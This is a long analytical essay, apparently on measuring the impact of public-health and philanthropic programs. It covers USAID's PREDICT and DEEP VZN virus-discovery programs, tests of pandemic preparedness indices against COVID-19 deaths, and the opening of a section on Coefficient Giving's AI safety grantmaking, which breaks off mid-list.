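In December 2012 the program announced that it had trained 1,500 people and discovered 200 new viruses, according to PR Newswire's *USAID Emerging Pandemic Threats Program Trains 1,500 in Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2012). The later totals in the table come from the UC Davis One Health Institute, the PREDICT Consortium's *PREDICT-2 COVID-19 Extension Summary* (2020) and GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024).

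| Reported result | How close it comes to preventing a pandemic |
|---|---|
| More than 164,000 animals and people sampled | Output |
| More than 1.3 million tests | Output |
| 1,173 viruses found, 958 of them new | Output |
| More than 6,800 people trained | Output |
| More than 60 laboratories strengthened | Output, but closer if they later detect outbreaks sooner |
| Advice to communities on avoiding bats | Output, but closer if people follow it |

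PREDICT found 931 new viruses according to VIRION, or 949 according to UC Davis. Any such count depends on how different a genetic sequence has to be before scientists call it a new virus. Dividing the whole budget by the number of new viruses gives about $210,000 each, but much of the money was spent on training and laboratories.

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, PREDICT's partners spent two and a half years sampling animals in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. AVMA's *Pandemic prevention program ending after 10 years* (2020) reports that they discovered a new ebolavirus, Bombali, and found Marburg virus in West Africa for the first time. Bombali has caused no known outbreak, and later laboratory studies suggest it is not very dangerous to people. The Marburg find was more valuable than the Bombali one because doctors already knew the virus could kill. In 2021 Guinea confirmed West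 Africa's first known human case of Marburg.

PREDICT's teams found only one new virus that is known to cause disease in people, and they found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak. The others may include future threats, but the total of 958 doesn't show how many.

### The case against prediction

In *Pandemics*, a comment in *Nature*, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) urged funders to spend on surveillance instead of prediction. Holmes had already made a detailed case for this with Geoghegan in *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise* (2017). They assumed that each of the world's 8.7 million species of animals, plants and other complex organisms carries about ten viruses of its own. That gives 87 million viruses, of which scientists had formally recognized 4,404.

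This figure exaggerates the task, because most of those viruses infect insects, plants and other hosts that rarely pass them to people. Estimates for mammals alone are much lower. *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* (Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes, 2021) cites one of 320,000 viruses and a more recent one of 40,000, of which perhaps 10,000 could infect people. Even if mammals carry only 40,000, PREDICT's 958 discoveries would be about 2 percent of them, and finding the rest at the same rate would take some 400 years. Sequencing has become much faster, so finding the viruses may be the easier part of the task.

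Few animal viruses ever spread among people. The H5N1 bird flu virus has repeatedly infected people without starting sustained human transmission. Geoghegan and Holmes also describe a flu virus that jumped from horses to dogs. It spread easily in crowded animal shelters but had not become established among pet dogs, probably because they meet too few other dogs. A scientist who studied only the virus's genes would have expected a much larger epidemic.

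A virus's genetic sequence may show which cells it could enter, but not whether it will spread from person to person. Scientists have long known which molecules flu viruses attach to, but this has not helped them predict the next flu pandemic. Location is not a reliable guide either. Mexico and Saudi Arabia looked low-risk on a well-known map of hot spots, but a pandemic flu virus then emerged in Mexico in 2009 and the MERS coronavirus in Saudi Arabia in 2012.

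When dangerous viruses are so rare, even a good test would flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose animals in a region carry 10,000 unknown viruses, ten of which could cause an epidemic. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones would identify about 509 viruses as dangerous. Developing a vaccine for each would cost about $250 billion, at $500 million per vaccine, the low end of FDA's estimate.

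### What the defenders answer

A list of 509 is still much shorter than one of 10,000, so it would be useful if the next step were cheap, such as testing people who live near the animals for antibodies. PREDICT scientists helped build SpillOver, a tool for this purpose that scores viruses using laboratory data, information about their hosts and surroundings, and expert opinion.

The 12 viruses at the top of SpillOver's ranking were all well known and had already infected people. This is limited evidence that the ranking works, because the tool counts past human infection as a sign of risk. A better test would leave out that information and check whether the same viruses still ranked highest. Wille and colleagues also found that the virus PREDICT CoV-35 ranked 21st, although scientists had only fragments of its genome, each 200 to 400 letters long, compared with about 30,000 letters in a complete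 coronavirus genome.

*The future of zoonotic risk prediction* predicts that computer models will become useful for estimating the risk from a new virus immediately after sequencing, but warns against overselling them. It says there is no substitute for laboratory experiments or general public health preparedness.

Supporters of discovery also argue that it is cheap compared with a pandemic. The Global Virome Project, a proposed and much larger successor, would cost $1.2 billion over ten years. *Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction* compares that with the far larger losses from COVID-19. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the project would pay for itself by lowering the chance of one by 0.012 percentage points. Nobody can show that the project would achieve even that small reduction. The paper also calls the 2018 slogan about surveillance outdated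 because the National Science Foundation began funding research on pandemic prediction in 2021. That funding shows that officials are interested in prediction, but it isn't evidence that prediction works.

The defenders' best argument is that PREDICT trained people and strengthened laboratories. A technician who has learned to identify an unknown virus in a bat can do the same for a sick patient. This training is useful even if nobody predicts the next pandemic virus, but a funder could train the same technicians without searching for new viruses, by having them test patients for known diseases.

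### What COVID-19 could show

PREDICT did not forecast or prevent COVID-19. The program was winding down when the pandemic began, and AVMA's report on its closure is dated January 15, 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China.

The failure is weak evidence about whether virus discovery can work. If PREDICT had found about 2 percent of mammal viruses at random, it would have had only a 2 percent chance of protecting against the one that caused the pandemic, even if every discovery led to perfect protection. Its real chances were somewhat better because its second phase focused on four virus families, including coronaviruses. But the failure shows that a decade of work in some 30 countries was not enough to protect the world.

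Virus researchers correctly identified the general threat. In a 2016 paper cited by GAO and partly funded by NIH, they warned that SARS-like viruses in bats could cause another outbreak. But SARS had killed nearly 800 people after emerging in 2002, so health officials already had good reason to worry about coronaviruses. The warning also did not lead to an approved coronavirus vaccine before 2020.

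GAO gives examples of field research helping the COVID-19 response. Scientists knew that SARS-like viruses enter cells through a protein called ACE2, and doctors used a drug based on that knowledge to treat a woman with severe COVID-19. She recovered, but one case is not enough to tell whether the drug worked. Experts also told GAO that research during the SARS outbreak had helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. That research was a response to an outbreak in people and took place years before PREDICT began.

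In April 2020 USAID gave PREDICT six more months to help its partner laboratories respond to COVID-19. A reviewer could check whether countries with these laboratories began reliable testing sooner than similar countries that had no help from PREDICT. The comparison would be imperfect, since USAID did not choose countries at random, but it would come much closer to measuring counterfactual impact than a count of viruses.

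### What later reviews found

GAO examined virus field research as a whole from April 2023 to April 2024, with PREDICT as one example. It reviewed scientific papers and documents from six agencies, interviewed officials and held a meeting of 12 experts with differing views. GAO concluded that the research had helped with outbreak response and had some power to predict. The experts said that the research "has not been shown and cannot be shown" to stop pandemics, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

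That is right for pandemics, but researchers can test some of the earlier steps. In Bangladesh, people collect palm sap in containers hung on trees, and bats that drink from them can leave Nipah virus behind. One of GAO's experts described bamboo screens that keep the bats out. Researchers could compare how often bats reach the sap with and without a screen, and then compare infections. But doctors first identified Nipah in sick people, so the example supports studying known threats more than searching for unknown ones.

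Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and his former student Aishani Aatresh reviewed whether finding viruses in animals had sped up work on vaccines and drugs. They identified 11 viruses that scientists had found in animals before they caused clusters of human cases. Three of these, monkeypox, Zika and Rift Valley fever, later caused major outbreaks, and early discovery had not left the world noticeably better prepared for them. At the time of their review, there was no approved human vaccine for any virus in 10 of the 26 families that infect people. Vaccine developers already had more known targets than they could handle.

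UTMB's *What is One Health?* (2025) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the search for new animal viruses had not really led to any vaccines. The review did not assess training, laboratories or efforts to keep people away from infected animals, so it can't settle whether PREDICT was worth its cost. It also notes that known viruses cause most outbreaks. Only two of the seven international health emergencies it counts, the 2009 flu and COVID-19, were caused by a new virus or strain, but COVID-19 killed far more people than the other six combined. A funder worried mainly about the worst pandemics should therefore give little weight to a count of outbreaks.

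Aatresh and Lipsitch recommend testing people who work closely with animals. The main reason, according to *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics*, is that an animal virus in a worker's airway already poses some risk to people. Researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), who do this kind of testing, support the proposal. They have found a dog-like coronavirus in pneumonia patients in Malaysia and signs of mild H5N1 infections among Texas dairy workers. These discoveries are also outputs, but each concerns a virus that has already reached people. The disadvantage is that the warning comes later, so a fast-spreading virus might escape containment before anyone tests the first patient.

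### DEEP VZN and the risk of the research itself

USAID launched a successor to PREDICT in October 2021 called DEEP VZN (Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), led by Washington State University. The program planned to spend $125 million over five years and collect more than 800,000 samples. DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety* lists the program's targets as coronaviruses and the families that include Ebola and Nipah.

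Two months later, two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, to shut the program down. According to the BMJ Group, critics in the White House and elsewhere feared that it could accidentally start a pandemic. Power promised a review of whether USAID could manage the risks. Senator James Risch of Idaho blocked the program's funding and wrote in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program* that USAID lacked the controls to keep dangerous viruses secure.

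Searching for viruses can add risk. A field worker might catch one from an animal, or a laboratory worker from a sample, and pass it on. A published list of the most dangerous viruses could also help someone who wanted to start an epidemic. In 2012 a biologist who had handled bats and rodents in South Sudan and Uganda fell ill with a previously unknown virus, later named Sosuga. Investigators thought bats were the likely source but could not prove it. The biologist had not always worn protective equipment.

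Officials told GAO that they knew of no reported infections from virus field research in the past ten years. GAO also found that agencies followed different reporting rules, so some infections could have gone unnoticed. Even if none of the roughly 500,000 samples PREDICT collected had infected anyone, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the infection rate at about one per 167,000 samples. At that rate, DEEP VZN's 800,000 samples could have caused up to about five infections, although most animal viruses do not spread between people.

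People who live near wild animals face similar risks every day. *Preventing the next pandemic* (Eaton, 2021) describes a PREDICT team's visit to two Ghanaian villages to test monkeys. The local chief was surprised, because his people were in daily contact with the animals and had never fallen ill. Fieldwork may therefore add little to the total number of exposures, but it can bring viruses from remote places into laboratories in large cities, where an infected worker could pass one to many more people.

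Pandemics are so costly that a small chance of preventing one can justify virus discovery, but a small risk of causing one also matters. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, raising the chance of one by 1 in 80,000 causes $125 million in expected harm, which equals DEEP VZN's entire budget. Nobody could measure the program's benefit or danger that precisely, so officials could not be sure it would do more good than harm. A stockpiled medicine that goes unused will probably waste money at worst, but a virus search could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, so it needs stronger evidence of benefit.

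In June 2023, USAID decided to end DEEP VZN. It told Senate aides in July, and the public learned of the decision in September from an investigation in *The BMJ*, a medical journal. USAID told the journal that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Its officials told GAO that studying new viruses before they reached people no longer fit the agency's global health priorities. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that DEEP VZN had received about 10 percent of its money and had not begun fieldwork. USAID therefore judged the program on its likely impact and risks, before it had any field results.

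### Funding since 2023

The US government has since cut much safer disease work too. In early 2025 the Trump administration paused foreign aid for 90 days and ordered projects to stop, which shut down health programs around the world, according to *Finalist*, The Pulitzer Prizes' page on Stephanie Nolen's reporting for *The New York Times*. USAID closed that July. NIH also ended CREID, a network of research centers on emerging diseases. *Innovation interrupted*, a list of cuts kept by the advocacy coalition GHTC, reports that this stopped a project to track high-risk viruses and strengthen outbreak response in West and Central Africa and Southeast Asia. PREDICT's critics had wanted governments to move money from virus hunting to surveillance of human disease, but these cuts reduced both.

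Researchers still disagree about what was lost. *The Wild Side of Science*, an editorial on rodents and bats, defends PREDICT by citing the more than 900 new viruses the program found. Others now look to computer forecasts. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* describes PandemicLLM, an AI model that predicts trends in hospital admissions one to three weeks ahead. Hospitals can check those forecasts within a month, but the model works on a disease that is already spreading and cannot identify the animal virus that will cause the next pandemic.

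## Pandemic preparedness scores and what COVID-19 showed about them

To find out which countries could cope with an epidemic, many funders use a preparedness index, which scores how ready each country is. The best known is the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), first published in October 2019, about two months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (Patel and Sridhar, 2021) reports that two years later the United States had more than 700,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country. The United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a good outcome.

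Two countries are too few to judge a ranking of 195. The pandemic killed people in almost every country, so researchers could compare the scores with deaths across most of the ranking, a test that few proxy measures for rare disasters ever get.

### How the scores are made

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. For each country, researchers answered 140 questions from published documents and data, with yes-or-no answers where possible. The answers feed 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and the quality of government. The overall score is a weighted average of the six:

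score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆

Each s is a category score from 0 to 100, and each w is its weight. A panel of 21 specialists advised on the weights, which ran from 12.8 to 19.2 percent. The indicators within each category are also weighted. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists the weights within prevention, including 19.5 percent for immunization and 14.4 percent for the oversight of research that could be misused. In 2019, the average country score was 40.2, and the United States scored 83.5.

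WHO and its partners developed the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. It checks whether countries can meet their duties under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on detecting, reporting and controlling outbreaks.

| | GHS Index (2019) | JEE |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | All 195 parties to the treaty | 110 volunteers by July 2020 |
| Who scores | Outside researchers | The country's own officials, then experts who visit for a week |
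| Evidence | Published documents and data | The officials' self-assessment and discussions with the visitors |
| Scale | 0 to 100 | 1 to 5, across 19 technical areas |
| Main purpose | Compare countries and press governments to fill gaps | Help one country plan and track its own progress |
| Main weakness | Misses anything a government has not published | Officials may grade themselves generously |

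To compare countries, researchers average scores across the 19 JEE areas into a "ReadyScore" from 0 to 100, although WHO did not design the evaluation for ranking. Governments use JEE reports to write national action plans, and donors use them to choose which gaps to fund. The Pandemic Fund, a grant program hosted by the World Bank, tracks its results partly through JEE scores. The GHS Index's influence comes more from publicity, since newspapers report its rankings and ministers dislike being near the bottom.

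The index relies on published evidence, so it is easy to check, but a government can gain points by posting a plan online without improving it. The index team invited all 195 governments to review their data, and only 16 replied.

Averaging can also hide a serious weakness in one category. A country with 90 in five categories and 30 in the sixth would get a high score of 80 if the weights were equal. But if stopping an epidemic required success in all six, and the scores were independent chances of success, the country would succeed only about 18 percent of the time (0.9⁵ × 0.3). In reality, success doesn't depend so strictly on every category, but a weighted average lets good laboratories make up for a government nobody trusts, and they might not do so in an epidemic.

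### The first validation study

*Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019* (Boyd, Wilson and Nelson, 2020) compared the index with other measures from before the pandemic. The index's correlation with the ReadyScore was 0.82 across 93 countries, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Its correlation with the share of deaths caused by communicable disease was −0.56 across 195 countries, so communicable disease tended to cause a smaller share of deaths in higher-scoring countries.

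The 0.82 is weak evidence that either score measures preparedness. Suppose each score is the sum of something they share and some random error of its own, with the same amount of error in both. The correlation between them is then:

correlation = variance of the shared part / total variance

A correlation of 0.82 means that the two scores share about 67 percent of their variation, but the shared part could reflect preparedness, national wealth or skill at producing documents. Some agreement was also built in, because the index team took information from published JEE reports and the two scores have several items in common. Boyd and colleagues acknowledged the overlap but argued that the correlation was still useful because the methods differ. The correlation suggests that the index is a reasonable stand-in for a JEE in countries that have never had one.

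The −0.56 correlation is better evidence because it compares the index with deaths, but wealth could explain much of it. In rich countries, people usually survive childhood infections and die decades later of heart disease or cancer, so the share of deaths from infection is lower whether or not the country has prepared for an epidemic. The data also included maternal and newborn deaths and deaths from malnutrition. The risk environment category had the strongest correlation with these deaths, at −0.71, and its correlation with income per person was 0.91. Detection and response, which are closer to what pandemic grants fund, had weaker correlations with deaths, at −0.39 and −0.37.

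Boyd and colleagues adjusted for income and population size and still found that the share of deaths from communicable disease was 4.8 percent lower for each ten extra points. In a fuller model with education, political stability and health spending, only education and political stability had statistically significant associations with these deaths.

They also found that 31 countries receiving American health security aid scored six points higher than similar countries without it. This suggests that donors can raise the score, though the United States may have chosen countries that were already improving. The comparison does not show whether raising the score saves lives.

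### The early COVID-19 results

Both scores performed poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. In mid-2020, analysts writing for Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the scores with reported deaths in the fifty days after each country's first death. Countries with higher scores had higher death rates, even after the analysts adjusted for age. Vietnam, 50th on the index, was among the most successful at containing the virus.

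Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared countries' scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. After adjustment for age and other differences between countries, neither score had a significant effect, while each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths.

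Researchers also tested whether countries with higher preparedness scores detected the virus sooner. By February 20, 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported cases. Air travel from China explained most of the difference in timing, and the preparedness scores explained very little more. This was a fairer test than the death toll because the index is meant to measure early detection, among other things, but 26 countries is a small sample.

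In 2022, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues published a much larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, in *The Lancet*. It covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 through September 2021. To account for uncounted infections and deaths, they used corrected estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center in Seattle. They analyzed the infection rate separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for age, income, altitude, smoking and other conditions that a government could not quickly change.

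None of the 12 preparedness measures they tried had a meaningful association with either result. "We tortured the data looking for a relationship," Joseph Dieleman, one of the researchers, said in Devex's *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong*. Higher trust, however, was associated with lower infection rates. The team estimated that if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, the world would have had about 40 percent fewer infections. This estimate assumes that trust itself prevented infections, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. Still, the researchers had no obvious reason to favor trust over preparedness, and their findings weakened the defense that bad death counts alone explained the early results.

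### Why the relationship could change direction

An invented example with two countries of ten million people shows how the same pandemic can produce opposite results:

| | High-scoring country | Low-scoring country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of deaths reported | 90% | 10% |
| Actual deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths expected at American rates for each age group | 25,000 | 8,000 |
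| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The high-scoring country did nine times worse than the other country on reported deaths, but the two did equally well on actual deaths. Because the high-scoring country has many more old people, who are far more likely to die if infected, it did about three times better after adjusting for age.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that rich countries reported about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths through 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9 percent. A 10 percent higher index score was associated with a death count about 11 percent more complete. A country could therefore look worse because it was better at counting deaths, which is itself part of being prepared.

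The correlation between preparedness scores and deaths also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked only at the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, where ages and record keeping are fairly similar. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and deaths per person was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The first wave mostly struck well-connected countries in western Europe, while some of the worst later waves struck the east, where scores tend to be lower. A study that stopped in the summer of 2020 therefore partly measured which countries were hit first.

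### Testing the index on excess deaths

Later studies mostly used excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. The measure includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, but also people who died because hospitals were full.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared 183 countries through the end of 2021. They calculated the ratio in the last row of the table above for each country:

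ratio = excess deaths / (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …)

Each u is the American COVID-19 death rate in one age group, and each p is the number of people of that age in the country. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths. After the adjustment, it was −0.39. After accounting for income, each five extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

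Those results used IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When the team switched to estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. Many poor countries do not register most deaths, so all three groups had to estimate excess deaths with statistical models. IHME's figures for low-scoring countries were generally two to three times WHO's. In the invented example, cutting the low-scoring country's deaths from 20,000 to 8,000 would reduce its ratio from 2.5 to 1.0, close to the other country's 0.8.

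Ledesma and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two seem to depend more on official COVID-19 counts, which are far too low in many poor countries. This is reasonable, but IHME's model also fills the gaps using other facts about each country. If those facts overlap with what the index measures, the model could create part of the relationship it appears to confirm. Five of the eight researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, or the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for it, though to their credit the team also reported unfavorable results.

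In *The Global Health Security Index*, a briefing on their December 2025 study, Boyd, Baker and Wilson argued that earlier work had wrongly grouped islands with other countries. An island can close its borders and keep a virus out even if its hospitals are poor. They analyzed 47 islands and 142 other places separately, adjusting for age, income and government corruption. They used the 2019 scores, which nobody could have changed in response to the pandemic.

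Islands had an average of 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, and their index scores made no difference. For the rest, higher scores went with fewer deaths. The researchers fitted their model to the cube root of the death rate, because a few countries had extremely high rates, and each extra point lowered the cube root by 0.046. For a country with 100 deaths per 100,000, the effect of ten more points works out like this:

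1. The cube root of 100 is 4.64.
2. Ten points lower it by 0.46, to 4.18.
3. The cube of 4.18 is about 73, so the model predicts about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000.

This is the strongest result in the index's favor, and separating islands makes sense. But the death estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME leads, so they do not resolve the disagreement with WHO.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modeled death counts by using only the 59 countries that had index scores and complete monthly records of deaths from 2015 through 2024. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not in later years. When the researchers split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the relationship weakened in both groups and was not statistically significant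 in most years. They concluded that the index mostly reflects the difference between richer and poorer countries.

Their data on deaths are the best in any of these studies, but most of the countries are well-off, and dividing 59 of them into groups makes a modest effect easy to miss. Together, the later studies make it unlikely that preparedness made outcomes worse, although the early correlations seemed to suggest it did. High-scoring non-island countries probably did somewhat better for their age structure, but there is much less evidence that the measures a donor can pay for were the reason.

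The results for individual indicators show the same pattern. In the 2023 study of 183 countries, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio, compared with −0.12 for practicing response plans and −0.03 for emergency operations. The risk environment was the only category that predicted lower mortality with all three sets of death estimates, and the JEE has no such category. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, a separate study of 96 countries, found that JEE scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 results but were associated with lower death rates from other infections.

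### Capacity or performance

The GHS Index team says the index measures a country's capacities but cannot predict how its leaders will use them. In explaining the 2021 edition, the team wrote that trust in government, social cohesion and the politicization of public health had probably been pivotal during COVID-19, and that nobody should use the index as a predictive model.

This is a fair defense against the complaint about the United States and the United Kingdom, since a country can have the capacities the index counts and fail to use them. The index does not have to predict each country's death toll. But if those capacities save lives, countries with more of them should have fewer deaths on average than similar countries with less, and a good enough comparison of many countries should show the difference.

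Defenders of the index sometimes argue inconsistently. The 2023 study of 183 countries describes the index as an inventory that was never meant to predict how countries would respond, yet it also treats the negative correlation as confirmation that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. If a favorable correlation is evidence for the index, an unfavorable one from equally good data must count against it.

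Critics wanted a new basis for measuring preparedness. Razavi, Erondu and Okereke (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index*, asked what value the index added before most of the results were known. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, requested by WHO's member states, said the scores' failure to predict outcomes showed the need for "a fundamental reassessment". It wanted measures of how systems work under real stress, including the points where decisions break down. Tan, Neill and colleagues, in *Assessing the role of qualitative factors in pandemic responses*, wanted assessments to cover leadership, social factors and the use of evidence.

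These proposals address what the scores missed, but leadership is hard to score in advance. A government can change at the next election, and an assessor who rated a president's judgment in 2019 would have been forecasting politics. Realistic exercises would come closer to what the panel wanted, though they cost more than a desk review and officials may rehearse for them.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defended the scores. They argued that death counts were unreliable, that one number cannot capture success in a long pandemic, and that comparing countries at a single point in time is a poor way to judge policies that kept changing. They also said the scores are meant to find gaps and hold governments to their commitments. In their view, the capacities the scores measure are necessary for a good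 response but not sufficient, and countries cannot hold each other accountable for having good leaders.

The points about data are right, and the later studies support them. These points also limit what a favorable result can prove. The claim that the capacities are necessary is a strong one that researchers can test. If it were true, nearly all poorly prepared countries would do badly, while well-prepared ones would have mixed results. Islands with weak health systems and closed borders are a clear exception. The GHS Index team's own analysis also found that some countries built capacity during the pandemic that they had lacked at the start. Many of these capacities are probably helpful, but COVID-19 did not show that a country must have them beforehand.

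A measure that no outcome could count against never gives a funder a reason to stop paying. Suppose a donor spends $100 million on laboratories and a country's score rises. The donor credits the laboratories if the country handles the next epidemic well and blames the president if it doesn't. The donor could repeat this for decades without learning whether the laboratories helped.

Such a measure can still be useful as a checklist. A donor can use it to see whether a country can test for Ebola, even if the scores don't correlate with pandemic deaths. Using the total score to claim that aid saved lives is harder to justify. For example, if a country of 50 million people with 193 excess deaths per 100,000 gained six points after it received aid, the model from the island study would predict about 13,000 fewer deaths. Crediting the aid with that reduction assumes that it caused the increase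 in the score and that the increase prevented deaths. If the country gained the points by publishing old plans, the increase could have prevented no deaths at all.

A better approach is to test each capacity against the first result it should produce. Laboratories should shorten the time to detection, and surveillance should make case counts more complete. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) tested preparedness scores against the completeness of counts. Higher overall scores were associated with more complete counts of infections, even after adjusting for income, but the indicator for real-time surveillance and reporting had no such association. A funder can respond to that kind of finding by checking whether the surveillance systems actually operate. American officials found a similar problem in vaccine factories that had equipment but almost no work.

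### What the UK inquiry found

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, could investigate how prepared one high-scoring country had actually been. Unlike index researchers, Hallett had the power to demand documents and question ministers and officials under oath. The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, dealt only with preparedness.

The report concluded that Britain had been badly prepared, although in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed it was among the best prepared countries in the world. The government had planned mainly for influenza and relied on a 2011 strategy based on the assumption that a new virus would spread widely whatever anyone did. Planners therefore paid too little attention to stopping transmission through mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. Responsibility was spread across so many committees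 and agencies that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

Britain had also held preparedness exercises in 2016. Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic with more than 900 participants, and a smaller exercise, Alice, covered an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus. Alice raised questions about protective equipment, contact tracing and quarantine that became urgent four years later. Officials recorded the lessons from both exercises, but they had not finished acting on most of the 22 from Cygnus when COVID-19 arrived.

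Britain would get full marks for Cygnus on a yes-or-no question about whether a country has held an exercise. The inquiry found the weakness by asking what officials did afterwards. The index did give Britain half marks or less for its numbers of epidemiologists, doctors and hospital beds, and for its plans to deal with shortages of protective equipment, as Boyd and colleagues noted in their 2020 validation study. These gaps were visible in the individual answers but not in Britain's overall ranking of second in the world.

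The inquiry also has limits. It took place after COVID-19 had arrived, when failures to plan for a coronavirus were much easier to see than they had been in 2016. It covered one country and reported more than four years after the virus reached Britain. Hallett concluded that better preparation could have avoided some of the deaths and costs, but the report did not estimate what share. It is therefore better evidence of what went wrong in the planning than of how much difference better planning would have made.

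Its ten recommendations included a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, published findings and plans for acting on them, outside "red teams" to challenge official advice, and an independent body to check preparedness. The government held a large exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. The exercise's value will depend on whether officials act on its lessons, and Parliament could check that within a year or two.

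### How the scores have changed

The index team revised its questions for the second edition, which was published in December 2021 and had 171 questions and 37 indicators. The team compared the 2019 scores with excess deaths and found that social polarization, social cohesion and perceived corruption had influenced the results. It then added measures of political and social risk, including government effectiveness. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) gives the scoring criteria and weights, so users can change the weights and recalculate the scores. The United States ranked first again, with 75.9 points.

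The team chose some of the new questions after seeing data on COVID-19 deaths, so correlating the 2021 scores with deaths in 2020 and 2021 partly tests the scores against data that shaped them. The 2023 study of 183 countries used the 2021 scores, but its results were almost the same with the 2019 edition, so this does not seem to have affected them much. The greater risk is that the new questions fit COVID-19 too closely, as Britain's plans had fitted influenza.

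WHO has revised the JEE as well, and both scores remain in use. By 2026 the index's website carried new scores for African countries and a message that the continent was making progress on health security and needed continued investment. Jang and colleagues suggest treating such scores as a rough guide to a country's general capacity, and advise governments to prioritize surveillance and strong institutions. Boyd and colleagues want future editions of the index to give more weight to border controls, which helped islands most and which the index barely measured.

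## Coefficient Giving: staff judgment, forecasts and career surveys in AI safety grantmaking

Researchers could compare pandemic preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths, but nobody can make a similar comparison for alignment research, because the disaster its funders fear most, people losing control of very capable AI systems, has not happened. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, relies mainly on its staff's judgment. The staff also record forecasts about their grants, survey people about their careers and count how many people enter the field.

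Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, including grants for global health and farm animal welfare. Its AI safety spending has grown especially fast. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

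Coefficient Giving's leaders say that staff time now limits them more than money does. Bergal (2026) writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team that funds recruitment and training has 11 people and makes up a third of the organization's AI grantmaking capacity, which implies about 33 grantmakers in early 2026. If that number stayed the same, each would be responsible for about $30 million of the expected $1 billion.

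### From proposal to renewal

Staff usually find grantees themselves, but they sometimes invite applications. In early 2025 they asked for research proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and planned to spend about $40 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, according to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. Partly because of this call, the organization made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million. The year before, it had spent $46 million.

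Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes what normally happens to a proposal:

1. A staff member, called the investigator, talks to the possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Some teams skip this step.
2. If the colleagues agree, the investigator looks into the plan, its likely problems and its budget. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time.
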